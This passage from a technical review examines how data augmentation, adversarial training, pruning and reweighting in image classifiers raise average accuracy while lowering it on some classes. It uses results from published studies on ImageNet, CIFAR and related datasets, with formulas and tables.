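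Very low accuracy on some classes also appears outside ImageNet. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) tested small versions of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 with a list of 96 animal species. The models named the right species for 37% to 44% of pictures and the right order, a much broader group, for 77% to 80%. Accuracy was 3.1% on mule deer, which the models confused with a close relative, and 17.1% on aardvarks, which they mistook for various unrelated animals. A matching margin compares the right answer with only one wrong answer, so it should detect confusion with a single species more easily than errors spread over many.

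## Data augmentation on ImageNet: a better average and worse results for some classes

Changing CLIP's prompts could raise overall accuracy while lowering it on the weakest classes. Training settings can have the same effect. The best-studied example is data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images so that the network rarely receives exactly the same image twice.

Some methods alter one image at a time. A random crop cuts out part of the image and enlarges it, colour jitter changes brightness, contrast and saturation, and Cutout blanks out a square. AutoAugment applies operations such as rotation in combinations that an automatic search has found to work well. Other methods combine two images. Mixup blends images $x_i$ and $x_j$ and their labels $y_i$ and $y_j$ in the same proportion:

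$$x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j .$$

An image blended from 70% dolphin and 30% lamp gets a label with the same proportions. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label between their classes according to the area each image covers.

### When a crop removes the object

ImageNet networks usually train on random resized crops. For each image, the program randomly picks a share of the picture to keep, between a lower bound and 100%, then cuts out a rectangle of that size and resizes it. With the usual lower bound of 8%, about a quarter of the crops keep less than 30% of the picture. Every crop keeps the label of the whole image, even if the object is no longer in it.

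Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, tested six trained networks on smaller and smaller crops to measure how much of an image a network needs. Average accuracy held up until the crops kept less than about 30% of the image. For some classes 8% was enough, but for others accuracy began to fall at around 50%, and almost half of all standard crops are smaller than that. Cropping can therefore make a balanced dataset unbalanced during training, because some classes have far fewer crops that still show the object.

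When a crop leaves out the labelled object, the network is trained on a wrong label. Let $f^*$ be the correct labelling and $f$ the trained network. Training pushes $f(T(x))$ towards $y$ for every crop $T(x)$ of an image $x$ with label $y$. If the object is not in the crop, $f^*(T(x)) \ne y$, so a network that fits all its training crops must differ from $f^*$.

### Stronger crops and weight decay

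Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the minimum crop area set at values from 100% of the image (no cropping) down to 8%, and averaged results over 20 networks for each setting. Overall accuracy rose as the minimum fell, reaching 77.1% at 8%. Over the same range, accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on barn spiders and from 62% to 40% on academic gowns. Each drop amounts to 11 of the class's 50 test images.

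These are extreme cases from 1,000 classes. To find out how common losses were, Balestriero and colleagues tested each class for evidence that cropping had not helped. They found it for 4.5% of classes at 95% confidence and 2.6% at 99%. If cropping had no effect on any class, the tests would still flag about 5% and 1% of classes by chance, so the 99% result is more convincing. The share also depends on the network. At 95% confidence, it was 1.0% for a vision transformer and 0.1%, or one class, for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network.

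Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, also helped some classes and hurt others. Neither method alters the images, so crops with the wrong label can't be the whole explanation.

No single crop setting is best for every class. Taking each class's accuracy from its best setting would give an overall accuracy of 79.4%, about two points above the standard setting. This is an upper limit because the calculation uses the same test images to choose the settings and to score them.

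The losses can also carry over to other tasks. Balestriero and colleagues froze the representations of their ImageNet networks and trained new classifier heads on iNaturalist. Accuracy on one class fell from 70% to 30% when the ImageNet training had included random crops. They had 10,000 classes to choose from, so this example doesn't show how common such large losses are.

Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, found similar differences on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-50 was most accurate on sandals when the crops removed 36% of the image's height and width, but its accuracy on coats started to fall at 10% and was near zero at 43%. With a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer, accuracy on coats and dresses fell only at stronger crops.

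These results support the general pattern but give little indication of how large the effect is on ImageNet. Angelakis and Rass averaged only four runs, and their CIFAR-100 networks peaked at about 41% overall accuracy, roughly half that of the networks Cui and colleagues used. At each setting they also cropped every training image to the same size. A network trained only on close-ups may fail on whole test images because of the change in scale, even if the crops still show the object.

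### Losses that disappear with better labels

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, put the largest losses on single ImageNet classes at about 20 points, at the crop setting that is best on average. They trained ten ResNet-50 networks at each of ten lower bounds $s$, from 8% to 99%, and measured the loss for class $k$ as

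$$\Delta a_k = \max_s a_k(s) - a_k(8\%) .$$

This compares the standard setting with the best setting for the class, so it can't be negative. Small values may be noise, because the best of ten measurements is usually a little too high.

| Lower bound | All classes | 50 most affected classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| 8% | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |

Going from mild to standard crops raises overall accuracy by 2.1 points and lowers accuracy on the 50 most affected classes by 5.2 points.

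Kirichenko and colleagues then rescored the networks with the ReaL labels, which allow several correct answers per image. The number of classes with a loss above four points fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11 points. Barn spiders, the most striking example in the earlier study, no longer showed a loss, and their accuracy was highest with the standard crops.

They also report that the 50 classes with the largest losses under the original labels lose five points under those labels but only about one under ReaL. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the labels. The 50 classes' losses under the original labels were partly due to chance, so they would probably look smaller on any other measure. The fall from 83 classes to 37 is better evidence, because it counts the affected classes separately under each set of labels. By that count, better labels remove a little over half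 of the larger losses.

### Four kinds of confusion

To explain the losses, Kirichenko and colleagues tracked how often the networks mistook one class for another as the crops became stronger. They left out animal classes, whose labels are less reliable, and sorted the confusions by how similar the two classes are in meaning and how often their ReaL labels occur on the same image. The overlap in the table is the share of one class's images that also have the other label.

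| Type | Example | Label overlap | Share of confusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Sunglass and sunglasses | 87% | 16% |
| Co-occurring | Academic gown and mortarboard | 72% | 21% |
| Fine-grained | Frying pan and wok | 9% | 53% |
| Unrelated | Bath towel and pillow | 0% | 10% |

For ambiguous classes, cropping mostly changes which of two suitable labels the network assigns. With stronger crops, the networks labelled more "sunglass" pictures "sunglasses" and made the opposite mistake less often. Accuracy also fell for "screen", ResNet-50's worst class in the results of Cui and colleagues, because the networks more often labelled screens as desktop computers or monitors.

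Co-occurring classes are different objects that often appear together. If a crop of a picture labelled "mortarboard" shows only the gown, the network learns to label gowns "mortarboard". The share of academic gowns that the networks labelled "mortarboard" was 18 points higher with standard crops than at its lowest. ReaL labels count this answer as correct when both objects are in the test picture, but not when the gown appears alone.

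Fine-grained classes look alike but seldom appear in the same image, so multi-label scoring can resolve few of the errors between them. A crop can remove the detail that distinguishes a wok from a frying pan. Confusions between unrelated classes are the rarest and perhaps the most worrying, because no change to the labels would make it correct to call a bath towel a pillow. Velvet, one of the hard classes discussed earlier, is in this group because the networks increasingly mistook it for purses and necklaces.

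Small differences in class size may also contribute. In ImageNet, 104 classes have fewer training images than the rest, and 21% of them were among the most affected classes. When crops make two classes look alike, the network may predict the one with more examples more often.

### Changing the crops for some classes

Balestriero and colleagues tried to prevent the losses by no longer cropping images from the classes that lose accuracy, but accuracy on those classes fell just as it had before. They suggest that cropping affects the whole network, so exempting a few percent of the classes changes little.

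Kirichenko and colleagues offer another explanation. If crops of cars often show only a wheel, the network learns to label wheels as cars, and accuracy on the "wheel" class falls. Leaving the wheel pictures uncropped doesn't help, because the misleading crops come from the car pictures.

They therefore looked for classes like "car", whose labels the network gave to more and more images of other classes as the crops became stronger. For each such class $l$, they chose the lower bound with the fewest errors of both kinds,

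$$s_l^* = \arg\min_s\,\big[FP_l(s)+FN_l(s)\big],$$

where $FP_l$ counts images of other classes that the network labels $l$, and $FN_l$ counts images of class $l$ that it misses. All other classes kept the standard 8%.

| Crops | All classes | 50 most affected classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| None for the classes that lose | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Adjusted for 10 classes | 76.7% | 55.0% |
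| Adjusted for 50 classes | 76.7% | 56.3% |

Accuracy on the affected classes is 5.2 points lower with standard crops than with mild ones. Adjusting the augmentation for 50 classes recovers 2.4 of those points and lowers overall accuracy by 0.1 points. Removing crops from the affected classes lowers their accuracy by another 11 points. With a vision transformer, adjusting the augmentation for ten classes raised accuracy on the affected classes from 52.3% to 55.5%.

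The true gain may be somewhat smaller, because Kirichenko and colleagues chose the classes and crop settings on the same validation images they used for scoring. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it requires first training networks at many crop settings. They tried a version that needs less compute, fine-tuning a finished network with adjusted crops, but accuracy on the affected classes fell by half a point.

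### Hard classes still gain on average

Cui and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about augmentation. They trained two networks with several augmentation methods and measured how accuracy changed on the easy, medium and hard thirds of the classes.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet, ViT-B** | 94.0% | 84.1% | 64.2% | 80.8% |
| AutoAugment | +0.9 | +1.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
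| Mixup | +0.5 | +1.2 | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| CutMix | +0.4 | +0.5 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| All three | +1.4 | +2.5 | +4.7 | +2.8 |
| **CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10** | 92.2% | 83.2% | 70.1% | 81.7% |
| AutoAugment | −0.5 | +0.3 | +2.6 | +0.8 |
| Mixup | −0.9 | +0.3 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| CutMix | 0.0 | +1.8 | +3.8 | +1.9 |
| Cutout | 0.0 | +1.0 | +2.4 | +1.2 |

The hard tier gains the most points in every row, but on ImageNet the three methods together remove only 13% of its errors, compared with 23% of the easy tier's. The hard tier gains about 1.7 points for each point gained in overall accuracy. Other improvements to the network have a similar rate, so augmentation seems to help hard classes about as much as they do.

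Some of the change on CIFAR-100 may come from the selection effect described earlier. The baseline has the same scores as the reference model that ranked the classes, so it is probably the same network. A retrained network would then tend to lose a little accuracy on the easy tier and gain a little on the hard one, even without augmentation. AutoAugment's half-point loss on the easy tier is small enough to come from this effect. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 ranked the classes, so any such bias affects all the ViT-B rows about equally.

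The tier results are compatible with the losses that Kirichenko and colleagues found. If all 50 of their most affected classes were in the hard tier of about 333 classes and lost 5.2 points each, while the other 283 gained 2.5, the tier average would still rise by 1.3 points. Cui and colleagues also plotted the change for each class and found that most hard classes, though not all, gained more than the easy ones.

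Cui and colleagues added their augmentation methods to networks that already trained on random crops, while Kirichenko and colleagues varied the crops themselves. In *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024) helped connect the two experiments by comparing ResNet-50 networks trained with and without random crops. On ImageNet, cropping narrowed the range of class accuracies by 3.0 points on average. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and a smaller version of ImageNet, it widened the range by 0.5 to 1.0 points, which is within the variation between crop settings. Cropping can therefore make accuracy on ImageNet more even overall while some classes get worse.

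Jiang and colleagues argue that accuracy gaps between classes are a problem with or without augmentation. Their method, CLAM, gives more weight to classes with low training accuracy but keeps every class's weight above zero. Without that limit, almost all the weight went to the current worst class, then another class became the worst, and training did not stabilize. CLAM raised average accuracy on the worst tenth of classes from 53.6% to 56.4% on CIFAR-100, but only from 35.9% to 36.7% on ImageNet.

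### Counting the classes that lose

Tier averages and ranges can't show which classes an augmentation method harms. That requires the change in accuracy for each class between two models,

$$\delta_c = a_c^{\text{new}} - a_c^{\text{old}} .$$

Lee, Lee and Kim (2023), in *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, report how many classes got worse and the average drop among those classes. They averaged at least five training runs per method.

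| Dataset and network | Method | Overall gain | Classes that lose | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-2 | Mixup | 0.8 points | 32 of 100 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-2 | CutMix | 1.1 points | 21 of 100 | 7.4 points |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-50 | Mixup | 1.5 points | 24 of 100 | 2.2 points |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-50 | CutMix | 3.0 points | 13 of 100 | 0.8 points |
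| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Mixup | 0.9 points | 332 of 1,000 | 2.2 points |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CutMix | 1.6 points | 225 of 1,000 | 2.0 points |

A report needs both the number of harmed classes and the total size of their losses, because a method can harm fewer classes but lose more accuracy in them. On WideResNet-28-2, CutMix harms fewer classes than Mixup, but its losses add up to 155 points across the classes, compared with 127 for Mixup. The overall gain hides how much accuracy moves in each direction. On ImageNet, Mixup's overall gain of 0.9 points combines gains that add 1.6 points with losses that subtract 0.7.

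Difficulty doesn't predict which classes will lose accuracy. Mixup raised PreActResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 7.3 points for beetles and lowered it by 6.7 for dolphins. Lee and colleagues found that some of the classes that lost accuracy had started with high accuracy and others with low, so sorting classes into tiers by initial accuracy would not have identified them.

DropMix reduces the losses by leaving a random share of the training images unmixed. With CutMix on WideResNet-28-2, it cut the number of classes that lost accuracy from 21 to 12 and the average loss from 7.4 to 2.6 points, and overall accuracy rose. On ImageNet, it cut the number of classes that lost accuracy from 332 to 316 for Mixup and from 225 to 187 for CutMix, but the average loss barely changed.

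Small losses may be measurement noise. Suppose Mixup truly raised every ImageNet class by 0.9 points, but the measured changes varied around that value with a standard deviation of two points, or one test image. A third of the classes would still appear to lose accuracy, almost exactly the share that Lee and colleagues found. But the average loss among those classes would be about 1.3 points, and the reported figure is 2.2, so at least some of the losses are larger than this amount of noise would produce.

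The uncertainty for a single class depends on how many images the two models classify differently. If the new model gets $b$ images wrong that the old one got right, and $g$ images right that the old one got wrong, then with $n$ test images

$$\delta_c = \frac{g-b}{n},\qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+g-\frac{(g-b)^2}{n}} .$$

If a class with 50 images loses five correct answers and gains three, its accuracy falls by four points with a standard error of 5.6, which is no evidence of a real loss. If it loses 13 and gains two, the fall is 22 points with a standard error of 7.1. Even that could be due to chance if it is the largest of 1,000 changes, so here too a researcher should select the classes on one set of images and measure their losses on another.

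A report on an augmentation method should name the worst-affected classes and give the number of classes that lose accuracy, along with their average and largest losses, using results averaged over several training runs. For ImageNet, it should also give these figures under multi-label scoring. Kirichenko and colleagues also advise training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two models' false positives as well as their accuracy. An increase in false positives can point to the class whose crops cause the errors, which may not be the class that loses accuracy.

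## Adversarial training and network pruning: costs that fall on a few classes

Data augmentation raises overall accuracy but lowers accuracy for some classes. Engineers knowingly accept lower overall accuracy when they use adversarial training to help a network resist images altered slightly to cause errors, or pruning to make a network smaller by removing weights. Papers usually report the drop in accuracy as one average, but the drop is much larger for some classes than for others.

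### Adversarial training on CIFAR-10

An adversarially trained network learns from images altered in ways that are hard to see. In most CIFAR-10 experiments, no colour value changes by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Ordinary accuracy is measured on unaltered test images, and robust accuracy on altered ones.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The table shows the two hardest and the two easiest classes.

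| Class | Error, ordinary training | Error, adversarial training | Increase | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 points | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 points | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 points | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 points | 34.3% |

With ordinary training, robust error is 100% for every class. Adversarial training lowers it by 66 points for cars but by only 17 for cats, the smallest reduction of any class. Cats also lose the most accuracy on unperturbed images.

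The increase in errors looks more even in relative terms, because errors roughly triple for both cats and cars. The gap may have widened simply because cats had more errors to begin with. Xu and colleagues also ask whether the larger gap merely follows from the lower average accuracy.

Benz and colleagues found that on ImageNet too, class differences were wider in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than in a standard one. Mostly the same classes did badly in both. They also compared how far each class's accuracy was above or below the average in five adversarially trained networks. The cosine similarity between any two networks was above 0.92, where 1 means an identical pattern, so the choice of network has little influence on which classes do badly.

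Ordinary accuracy doesn't always show which classes are vulnerable. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) gives an example of three classes with similar accuracy, one of which lies much closer to the decision boundary, so smaller changes to its inputs can cause errors.

### Why the boundary moves against the hard class

Xu and colleagues analysed two equally common, normally distributed classes to distinguish a wider accuracy gap between classes from a drop in average accuracy. The hard class is more spread out than the easy one.

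An example with a single feature shows the effect. Suppose the easy class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The classifier assigns every image above a threshold to the hard class. To be robust, it must also classify images correctly after alterations that move them by up to 1 towards the other class. The best threshold is then the one that would be best for classes with means of −1 and 1 and the same standard deviations.

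| Threshold chosen for | Threshold | Easy-class error | Hard-class error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Altered images | 0.24 | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% |

Both rows give errors on unaltered images. The average error rises by less than two points, but the gap between the classes grows from 7 points to 18. Xu and colleagues prove that the boundary always moves in this direction in their model, as long as the alterations are smaller than the distance from each class centre to the midpoint.

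The proof shows that the gap between classes can widen without much loss in average accuracy. It doesn't fully describe CIFAR-10, because errors on the easy class fall in the model, whereas errors on cars and ships rose as well in CIFAR-10.

### The role of class imbalance

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, studied two classes with the same spread, one of them $R$ times as common as the other. In one of their examples, the errors on unaltered images are

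$$\text{error}_{\text{rare}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln R}{2s}-m\right),\qquad \text{error}_{\text{common}}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\ln R}{2s}-m\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The distance from each class centre to the midpoint, using only the features the classifier relies on, is $m$. The distance that remains after the worst permitted alteration is $s$. With ordinary training, $s$ equals $m$.

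The example has four strong features and 48 weak ones, and the common class is about 7.4 times as frequent as the rare class, so $\ln R=2$. An ordinary classifier uses all 52 features, with $m=s=4$, and misclassifies fewer than 0.1% of images in each class. An alteration can reverse the weak features, so a robust classifier ignores them, which leaves $m=2$ and $s=0.5$. The rare class's error rises to $\Phi(2-2)$, or 50%, while the common class's error stays below 0.1%.

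If the classes were equally common, the robust classifier would have an error of 2.3% on both. Ignoring the weak features therefore adds little error by itself, and imbalance accounts for nearly all of the rare class's loss of accuracy. Hu and colleagues prove that when both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, robustness widens the gap in error between them whenever one class is more common.

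The result doesn't hold for every kind of data. With heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much more common, robustness can narrow the gap if the class centres are far apart. If the imbalance is severe enough, both classifiers assign everything to the common class and have the same gap.

Hu and colleagues also trained simple networks on two classes at a time. On handwritten digits, the extra gap from adversarial training grew with the imbalance ratio. On CIFAR-10, it almost vanished at ratios of 5 and 10, because ordinary training already left the rare class with near-zero accuracy.

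### Larger gaps on CIFAR-100

In *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models*, Ahn compared training methods on balanced CIFAR-100 with a small ResNet-9. The methods included PGD, the standard form of adversarial training; TRADES, which balances performance on original and altered images; and FRL, Xu and colleagues' remedy for class gaps. FRL tests the network on held-out images during training, then gives classes with well-above-average error more weight or larger alterations to their training images.

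| Training | Overall | Best class | Worst class | Standard deviation across classes | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4% | 91% | 39% | 12.7 points | 0.0% |
| PGD | 49.6% | 87% | 1% | 21.6 points | 22.3% |
| TRADES | 47.7% | 87% | 11% | 17.3 points | 19.6% |
| TRADES + FRL | 43.7% | 81% | 18% | 13.7 points | 15.9% |

All columns except the last show ordinary accuracy. With PGD, best-class accuracy falls by 4 points and worst-class accuracy by 38. The FRL row is also relevant to Xu and colleagues' question about averages. The FRL network has lower overall accuracy than the PGD network but much less spread between classes, so a low average doesn't necessarily mean a wide gap.

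In Xu and colleagues' own test on CIFAR-10, the version of FRL that changes only the weights cut worst-class error from 33.8% to 22.5% and raised average error by half a point. On CIFAR-100, it raised worst-class accuracy by 7 points but lowered overall accuracy by 4.

Ahn's networks kept most of their accuracy on chairs even with the strongest training alterations, while PGD's accuracy on foxes fell below 20%. One network memorised the training images of foxes, reaching over 80% robust accuracy on them but 0% on the test images of foxes. Averaged over the adversarial methods, robust accuracy was below 13% in seven of the 20 superclasses, including people and four groups of mammals, and above 19% in the other 13.

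These results come from one small network, and its single-class figures are noisy. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) uses a steadier measure on CIFAR-100, the average robust accuracy of the worst 10% of classes. It also reports that worst-class robust accuracy fluctuates considerably during training.

### Measuring disparity with the GF-Score

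Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, measure robustness by class without altering any images. If a network gives probability $p_y$ to an image's correct class, the image's score is

$$g=\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big(p_y-\max_{j\ne y}p_j,\;0\Big).$$

The score is zero for a misclassified image and at most about 1.25. Under the method's assumptions, no alteration smaller than $g$ can change the prediction. Averaging over the images of class $k$ gives a class score $S_k$. With $K$ classes and a mean class score of $\bar S$, Shah and colleagues define a robustness disparity index (RDI), a normalized robustness Gini coefficient (NRGC) and a worst-case class robustness (WCR):

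$$\text{RDI}=\max_k S_k-\min_k S_k,\qquad \text{NRGC}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|S_i-S_j|}{2K^2\bar S},\qquad \text{WCR}=\min_k S_k .$$

The Gini coefficient is the measure that economists use for income inequality, and zero means perfect equality.

Suppose three classes score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The disparity index is 0.5 and the worst-class score is 0.1. The pairwise differences are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and the double sum counts each twice, so the Gini coefficient is 2.0 / (2 × 9 × 0.4), or 0.28. If every score halves, the disparity index falls to 0.25 and the worst-class score to 0.05, but the Gini coefficient stays at 0.28. The disparity index can therefore be low simply because all the scores are low.

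Shah and colleagues applied these measures to 22 published models, all trained for robustness. "Cat" had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and "dog" in the other four. The disparity index ranged from 0.11 to 0.43 on the CIFAR-10 models and was close to its maximum on the five ImageNet models, ranging from 1.13 to 1.23.

With 1,000 classes, the index reaches such values if one class scores near the top and one near zero, so it gives little information about the other 998. On ImageNet, the worst-class score was at most 0.009 and rounded to zero for two of the five models. The worst class was velvet in three of them. (Shah and colleagues call it "viaduct", but the code they give, n04525038, is ImageNet's code for velvet.) Overlapping labels may explain part of velvet's low score, because a network that divides its probability between two suitable labels has a small margin.

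They also conclude that more robust models tend to have larger class disparities, but this depends on the measure. The five CIFAR-10 models with the highest average scores have the five lowest Gini coefficients, and on ImageNet the two measures rank the models in exactly opposite orders.

The scores also depend on how confident a network is. The CIFAR-10 models with the lowest and highest disparity index have almost the same robust accuracy in attack-based tests, 73.7% and 72.9%, but their average scores are 0.105 and 0.488. Much of the difference in their disparity index therefore probably reflects confidence. The finding about cats is more reliable because it comes from comparing classes within each model.

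### Testing each class after pruning

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, which saves memory and computation. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet without pruning and 30 more at each of several pruning levels. They pruned by gradually zeroing the smallest weights during training. They also tested quantization, which stores each weight with less precision.

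Pruning lowers overall accuracy slightly, so they tested whether each class changed by more or less than the average. For class $c$ in network $k$, they subtracted the network's overall accuracy $A_k$ from its accuracy on the class:

$$d_{c,k}=a_{c,k}-A_k .$$

They then compared the 30 values from pruned networks with the 30 from unpruned ones, using Welch's t-test:

$$t=\frac{\bar d_{\text{pruned}}-\bar d_{\text{full}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{pruned}}/30+s^2_{\text{full}}/30}} ,$$

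where $\bar d$ is the mean of each set of values and $s$ its standard deviation. Suppose overall accuracy falls from 76.7% to 75.0% and accuracy on one class from 80% to 76%. The class was 3.3 points above average and is now 1.0 above, a relative loss of 2.3 points. If both standard deviations are 3 points, the standard error is 0.77 and $t$ is about −3. The p-value is then about 0.004, below the threshold of 0.05, so the class counts as significantly changed.

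| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes significantly changed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.6% | 637 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 |
| 8-bit weights, dynamic range | 76.1% | 144 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed point | 76.5% | 119 |

At a threshold of 0.05, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would appear to change by chance, so the counts of 58 and 68 are weak evidence. The 372 classes at 70% pruning are far more than chance would produce, although overall accuracy fell by only 1.7 points.

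The counts include both classes that did better than average and classes that did worse. Hooker and colleagues report that the average loss was much larger than the average gain, so the losses were concentrated in fewer classes. They describe the affected classes as a small subset, which does not fit well with the 637 classes affected at 90% pruning. On CIFAR-10, at most two of the ten classes changed significantly at any pruning level.

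All the networks faced the same 50 test images per class, so even a significant change might not hold on new images.

Some of the images affected by pruning have doubtful labels. Hooker and colleagues identified images whose most common prediction differed between pruned and unpruned networks, and compared them with other images in a study with 85 volunteers. Of the images whose prediction differed, 20% had a wrong or inadequate label and 59% showed several objects, compared with 9% and 40% of the other images.

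### Light pruning, heavy pruning and retraining

Good, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, asked whether pruning mainly hurts classes that are already weak. They expressed each class's distance from overall accuracy $A$ as a share of $A$,

$$B_c=\frac{a_c-A}{A},$$

and fitted a line through the values before and after pruning. A slope above 1 means that relative gaps widened. If two classes fall from 90% and 70% to 70% and 50%, the gap stays at 20 points, but $B_c$ grows from ±1/8 to ±1/6 and the slope is 4/3. The measure can therefore rise just because overall accuracy falls. Good and colleagues answer that removing weights at random also lowers accuracy but doesn't push the slope above 1.

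One pruning study trained 30 networks for each combination of architecture and dataset, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Heavy pruning widened the relative gaps in class accuracy, especially in smaller networks and on harder datasets. Light pruning narrowed the gaps and raised overall accuracy, but the pruned networks also received extra training, which may account for some of that improvement.

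Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, separates the effect of pruning from that of retraining for a vision transformer on ImageNet. The original network's accuracy was 83.7%, and it fell to 80.4% after Zhang removed 70% of the weights and briefly retrained the network. The same retraining without pruning gave 81.6%, so pruning explains only 1.2 of the 3.3 points lost. Retraining alone changed the predicted class for 10% of images, and pruning with retraining changed it for 12%. Anyone who compared the pruned network only with the original would therefore attribute to pruning many changes that retraining caused. Hooker and colleagues avoided this problem by training all their ImageNet networks from scratch for the same number of steps.

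Pruning without retraining can severely reduce accuracy on single classes. When Zhang removed 70% of the network's weights at once, accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%. Zhang had already identified the parts of the original network that were enough to reproduce its decisions about alligators, and restoring the removed weights in those parts brought accuracy back to 92%. Across 100 classes, restoring the removed weights in the parts identified for each class undid 93% of the damage, measured by the log probability of the correct label. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

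The harm to individual classes also depends on the pruning method. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) studied small networks that detect intrusions from tabular data, and traced most of the class-level damage to a fixable flaw in pruning each layer separately. Pruning usually leaves the first layer of large image networks intact, so the finding may not apply to them.

A developer choosing how far to prune can track the accuracy of the weakest class. *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025) plots the lowest class accuracy at each pruning level and reports the area under the curve. A pruning method gets a low value if any class's accuracy collapses early, even if average accuracy stays high.

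## Margin regularization: a 2026 method tested on the hard classes

Xu and colleagues narrowed the accuracy gap between classes in adversarial training by giving more weight to the weak ones, but overall accuracy fell somewhat. The same approach has mostly moved errors from hard classes to easy ones in ordinary training on balanced data. A 2026 method called MR2 changes the margin by which the correct class's score must exceed the others, requiring a larger margin for some classes than for others, and leaves the class weights unchanged.

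### Reweighting and robust optimization on balanced data

Cui and colleagues adapted two reweighting methods from long-tailed data. Both methods rely on class sizes, which are equal here, so they replaced the size of class $c$ with an "effective frequency". This is the average probability that a trained network gives to the correct label on the class's validation images $X_c$:

$$\text{EF}(c)=\frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x_i\in X_c}p_c(x_i).$$

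A hard class has a low effective frequency, so the method treats it as rare. On ImageNet, as described earlier, the better of the two methods correctly classified about 330 more images in the hard tier and 450 fewer in the other two. On CIFAR-100, it gained 0.3 points on the hard tier and lost 0.7 on the easy one.

Some loss of this kind is built into reweighting. Suppose that among images that look alike, 60% belong to an easy class and 40% to a hard one. The easy class is the best guess, with a 40% chance of error. If errors on the hard class count double, guessing the easy class has an expected weighted error of 0.8, while guessing the hard class has one of 0.6. The network therefore learns to guess the hard class and is wrong 60% of the time. In *Balancing the Scales*, Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2025) prove for two classes that training with unequal error weights does not reliably lead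 to the best overall accuracy, even with unlimited data.

LfF and JTT, which put extra weight on individual images, lowered accuracy on every tier of CIFAR-100. Researchers developed such methods for data with a misleading cue, such as the background behind a bird. Cui and colleagues concluded that these methods can't handle data as complex as CIFAR-100.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains against whichever group has the highest loss. With classes as the groups and $L_c$ as the loss on class $c$, the goal is

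$$\min_f\ \max_c\ L_c(f).$$

Reweighting targets the worst class directly, but only on the training images. A network that fits nearly all of these images has a low loss on every class, and the class with the highest training loss may not be the one with the lowest accuracy on new images. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports such a mismatch in adversarial training and argues that it limits how well reweighting works.

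### Why margins based on class size become equal

Many long-tailed methods add a margin $\Delta$ to the loss. For an image of class $y$ with scores $z$, the loss becomes

$$\ell=\ln\Big[1+\sum_{y'\ne y}\exp\big(\Delta_{yy'}+z_{y'}-z_y\big)\Big].$$

BSCE uses the margin $\Delta_{yy'}=\ln(N_{y'}/N_y)$, where $N_y$ is the number of training images in class $y$. If class $y$ has 5 images and class $y'$ has 500, the margin is $\ln 100$, or 4.6, so the rare class's score must be 4.6 higher to reach the same loss as without the margin. If both classes have 500 images, the margin is $\ln 1=0$ and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. LDAM uses a margin proportional to $N_y^{-1/4}$, which is the same for every class on balanced data, so neither formula can favour the hard classes there.

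### A margin for each class

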